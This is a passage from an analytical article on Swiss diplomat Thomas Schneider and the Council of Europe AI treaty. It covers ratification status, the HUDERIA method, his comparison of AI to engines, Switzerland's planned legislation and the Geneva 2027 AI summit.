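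The first reply proves little, because a chair who leaned towards one side could still annoy everyone. The second describes what a chair should do, which is what he was accused of not doing. Swissinfo challenged the third. The committee's terms of reference require a global view of the subject and consultation with international partners, but do not require it to win as many signatures as possible. Schneider answered that the negotiating partners wanted a text with wide appeal. The decisions of 2022 partly support him, because at its first meeting the committee unanimously recommended a treaty open to non-members. But they do not settle how much the committee should concede to get those countries to sign.

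Switzerland's support for the opt-in model made Schneider's position more awkward. At ICANN, a colleague had spoken for Switzerland during the main dispute, but in Rome the list of participants named Schneider as both chair of the committee and head of the Swiss delegation, alongside a legal adviser from the foreign ministry. This overlap gave critics a fair reason to ask about his neutrality, but it is not evidence that he used the chair to advance the Swiss position. The published accusations are not evidence of this either. They come from anonymous people, and the passage Swissinfo quotes cites no particular ruling or draft.

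The EU had argued for the stronger model but still signed on the first day, so the outcome was not simply an American victory either. Some participants defended Schneider, telling Swissinfo that Council of Europe conventions are usually abstract because each country has to fit them into its own legal system. Before the last round, Schneider said he did not know whether the United States would sign. It did, but ratification requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Swissinfo found wide agreement that this was unlikely.

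### Signatures and ratifications

Under Article 30, five signatories, "including at least three member States of the Council of Europe", must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

Several websites have reported that the treaty has already entered into force. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) announced that it would take effect on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The Dutch government's treaty table shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed in its own name. In February 2026, Schneider still spoke of entry into force as a hope.

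The 21 signatories in the table are fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Albania is the latest, having signed on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council, because the EU is not one. Those three will probably have to come from the fifteen that have signed, none of which belongs to the EU.

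## What Schneider argues about governing AI, and the work since 2024

Schneider handed the chair of the AI committee to Mario Hernández Ramos in September 2024 and stayed on as vice-chair until the committee's mandate ended in 2025. A new body, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), took over the work on 1 January 2026. It also promotes the treaty until the parties can set up their own conference, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

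CDNET first met in Strasbourg from 15 to 17 April 2026 and elected the same pair, Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) also lists Schneider as CDNET's representative to the media and information society committee, which he had once chaired. Members had not yet decided whether CDNET would cover only AI or other new technologies too. They admitted 34 organisations as observers, including Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy.

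Schneider has continued to promote the treaty at international events. On a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, he stressed the importance of including all stakeholders in the Council's AI work, according to the Council of Europe's *Thomas Schneider, former Vice-Chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. This overstates how inclusive the negotiations were, since NGOs were kept out of the drafting group.

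### HUDERIA

The AI committee also left its successor HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is voluntary guidance for governments, companies and others who have to apply the treaty's broad principles to specific systems.

Jordi Ascensi Sala, who led Andorra's delegation, explained the method at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). Assessors begin with the context in which people develop and use the system. They judge possible harms by their scale, scope, probability and reversibility, and they consult the people the system may affect. A city that wanted software to rank applicants for social housing, for example, would ask how badly a wrong ranking could hurt a family, how many families it could affect, how likely the error was and whether officials could correct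 it. The city would repeat the assessment as the system changed.

CDNET is now adding practical parts to the method, including guidance on consulting affected people, on who is responsible for what during an AI project, and on public procurement. Several members want the method to be simple enough for small companies to use.

Schneider's part in HUDERIA is unclear. The April meeting report lists no task for him on it, but records that the old committee's bureau, which included him as vice-chair, helped prepare the meeting's working documents. He has publicly supported this kind of work, saying at a UN forum in Geneva later in 2026 that authorities need concrete mechanisms as well as sound legal principles, according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum*.

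### AI as an engine

Schneider's main argument about AI governance is a comparison with engines. He set it out most fully on 20 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The text is in Schneider (2026), *From New Delhi to Geneva*.

AI automates mental labour, he said, much as engines automated physical labour. People put engines into vehicles to move goods and passengers, and into machines to make food and other products. Over 200 years, societies have built up thousands of technical, legal and social norms to govern these uses, and nobody expects one institution or legal instrument to cover them all. Some norms cover the machines, and others cover the infrastructure, the people who develop and operate the machines, or the people whom the machines affect. Countries have harmonised these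 rules to different degrees, coordinating closely on aircraft, which cross borders all the time, and less on cars, which people mostly drive locally.

Schneider concluded that no single body or treaty would be enough to govern AI, because AI is too broad and its effects depend too much on context. Governments would have to "live with a certain complexity". He presented his own treaty as one important instrument that would need "many more binding and non-binding" ones alongside it. He also wanted to build on existing forums, such as the Internet Governance Forum and the OECD, and to bring stakeholders together "in their respective roles", the phrase from the Tunis summit.

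He had made the same comparison at a UN event in 2024, while he still chaired the AI committee. He said that governments regulate drivers and infrastructure and protect the people affected. "It's not the engine; it's the function of the engine," he added, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, and he wanted the same logic for AI. The New Delhi text is broader, with norms that regulate "not only the engines themselves" but also the machines they drive. Schneider left out that phrase when he spoke. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he refers to technical, legal and "non-written societal norms" that guide people in using machines.

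This difference in wording matters because the engine corresponds to the general-purpose model, which a company trains once and others then put to thousands of uses. If governments should regulate only the function, they have little reason to make rules for the model itself.

### Where the comparison falls short

The comparison explains well why rules should differ by use. The same model can correct a student's spelling or help a hospital decide which patients to treat first, and the hospital needs stricter rules. The comparison is less helpful with risks that arise before anyone has chosen a use. A model that can break into computer networks or give useful advice on making a weapon already has that ability when its training ends. Its developer may lose control of it during testing, or someone may steal it. Rules for hospitals, banks and schools would not prevent either.

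Other proposals deal with the model directly. The EU's AI Act regulates many systems according to their use, but it also requires makers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, and makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in November 2026 and proposed that governments be able to block risky training before the model is finished. The same month, ministers at a UN summit in Barbados discussed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

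Schneider could repair part of the comparison by pointing out that aviation authorities certify aircraft engines as products in their own right, which is a precedent for rules on the engine. A general-purpose model is also more like an aircraft than a car, because its developer can offer it in almost every country through the internet. By Schneider's own reasoning about aircraft and cars, such models should be among the first candidates for common international rules, though he did not say so in New Delhi. Engines are a poorer precedent for Amodei's proposal, because an engine on a test bench endangers few people outside the building.

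Speed is another difficulty. Schneider pointed out that governments are still adapting the rules for engines after 200 years, but this is reassuring only if they have enough time to adapt to AI. He seems to doubt that they do. In *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), he said that legislative procedures had become too slow for technological change. He thought democracies would need more agile ways of adapting their rules and of representing a changing population, including across national borders and possibly with the help of AI. This is more radical than anything in his speech, but he did not explain how it would work.

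The conclusion also depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, prefers to compare AI with nuclear energy, systemically important banks, and chemical and biological hazards. Governments have international arrangements for the extreme risks in all these fields. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, wants one for AI too, along with independent testing of models that their makers now largely check themselves. He concedes that AI differs from each of his examples. They are a better guide than engines to rare disasters, but a worse one to the everyday uses of AI.

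Schneider took no position on catastrophic risk or on humans losing control of AI in either the New Delhi speech or the SATW interview. In New Delhi he spoke only of "legitimate concerns and risks" that governments should address while allowing innovation.

### Old rights and compatible rules

Schneider also argues repeatedly in his talks that AI does not call for new human rights. At the 2024 event he said governments had drafted the treaty to make sure that existing rights, and existing protections for democracy and the rule of law, apply where people use AI.

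That is a fair account of the treaty's purpose, but the text does add new safeguards to help people use their existing rights. It contains requirements on documentation, ways to complain, and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. For example, a woman rejected by a hiring program because of her sex already had a right to equal treatment, but she can hardly use it if she doesn't know that a program made the decision or has no record to challenge.

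Schneider also argues that countries need compatible rules, though not the same ones. In New Delhi he said that the treaty lets states fit its principles into their own legal traditions, so that their systems would be "although not identical, but at least interoperable". In practice, a company might be able to use much of the same risk assessment in several countries. But it is not yet clear how much compatibility "interoperable" implies. In April 2026, nearly two years after ministers adopted the treaty, CDNET was still discussing what "interoperability" should mean in its own work and set up a working group to map the subject.

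Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, gave a less flattering reason for the treaty's general wording. Speaking in a personal capacity at the 2025 session on HUDERIA, he said that the negotiators had only about a year and a half and that people should judge the result with this in mind. He did not think the convention was perfect, but he considered it a success and a starting point. His explanation is compatible with Schneider's, since broad principles are quicker to agree on and easier for different countries to accept.

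### Switzerland's own law

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decided to ratify the treaty. Switzerland had signed by 12 May, when Finke listed it among the signatories. It has to adapt its own law before it can ratify, and the government gave itself until the end of 2026 to draft the changes.

In the SATW interview, Schneider described the plan as a middle way. Switzerland would change the law sector by sector where possible and reserve general rules for matters central to fundamental rights. The draft would focus on the public sector and bind private companies only where fundamental rights require it, for example on transparency. The Federal Office of Justice is working out the legal details, while OFCOM coordinates voluntary measures such as industry codes of conduct.

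This is close to the opt-in model that Switzerland favoured in the treaty negotiations. Schneider defends it by arguing that markets need some rules to function. Investors want stable conditions, he said, and customers have to trust that someone will limit the damage. He defined "smart regulation" as the simplest and least bureaucratic way to provide that stability and trust. Few companies would object to that definition, but it leaves open which rules are worth their cost.

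On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council reviewed the work so far, including OFCOM's first results. It was still preparing the binding measures and planned to add guidelines and voluntary commitments, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). It also wanted a survey of where public authorities use AI and what risks this creates. Even if the draft appears on time, it must go through a public consultation before parliament takes up the bill. Switzerland is therefore unlikely to be among the next few states to ratify the Council of Europe treaty.

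### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government first announced its interest in June 2025. By then OFCOM and the foreign ministry were already in contact with the Indian organisers, according to a now-public discussion paper from OFCOM's parent department, UVEK (2026). Swissinfo reported that President Guy Parmelin confirmed the offer in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Schneider gave his speech the next day.

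In it he said that Switzerland had not yet decided on the summit's focus and would develop it with others. The Swiss would "only be the facilitators" and would first look for areas where countries shared a vision and were willing to move. He told SATW much the same, adding that a small country cannot impose its ideas and that the summit would concentrate on topics with a chance of the broadest possible consensus. He worked in a similar way at ICANN and in Strasbourg. This method is sensible for a host with little power, but it tends to keep the most divisive subjects off the agenda.

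Schneider then helped collect ideas for the Geneva 2027 AI Summit by moderating a workshop at a 2026 conference in Zurich for about 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society. He moderated it with Markus Reubi, the foreign ministry's project lead for the summit, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. An online call for input drew 55 submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026).

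But he does not run the summit. On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate responsible for overall coordination. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) puts OFCOM's parent department in charge of preparations and does not mention Schneider. It gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

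Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of that department, has a different emphasis from Schneider. In July 2026 Rösti said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Schneider had told his audience in New Delhi that the world would need many more norms, some of them binding. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because many narrow rules could still form a light system, but they would lead people to expect different things from the summit. In September Rösti said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He also acknowledged that one country alone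 cannot answer many of the open questions about regulation. Schneider also counts promoting Switzerland among the summit's aims, but lists it after the contribution to international governance.

In early October, members from all parliamentary groups demanded that the summit put global AI risks at its centre, as Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories filed a motion for the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from highly capable AI. The Federal Council shared part of their concern but opposed the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A separate cross-party motion called for an ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. Andrey, one of its supporters, wrote on 25 November that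 the government had hesitated at first but now recommended accepting it.
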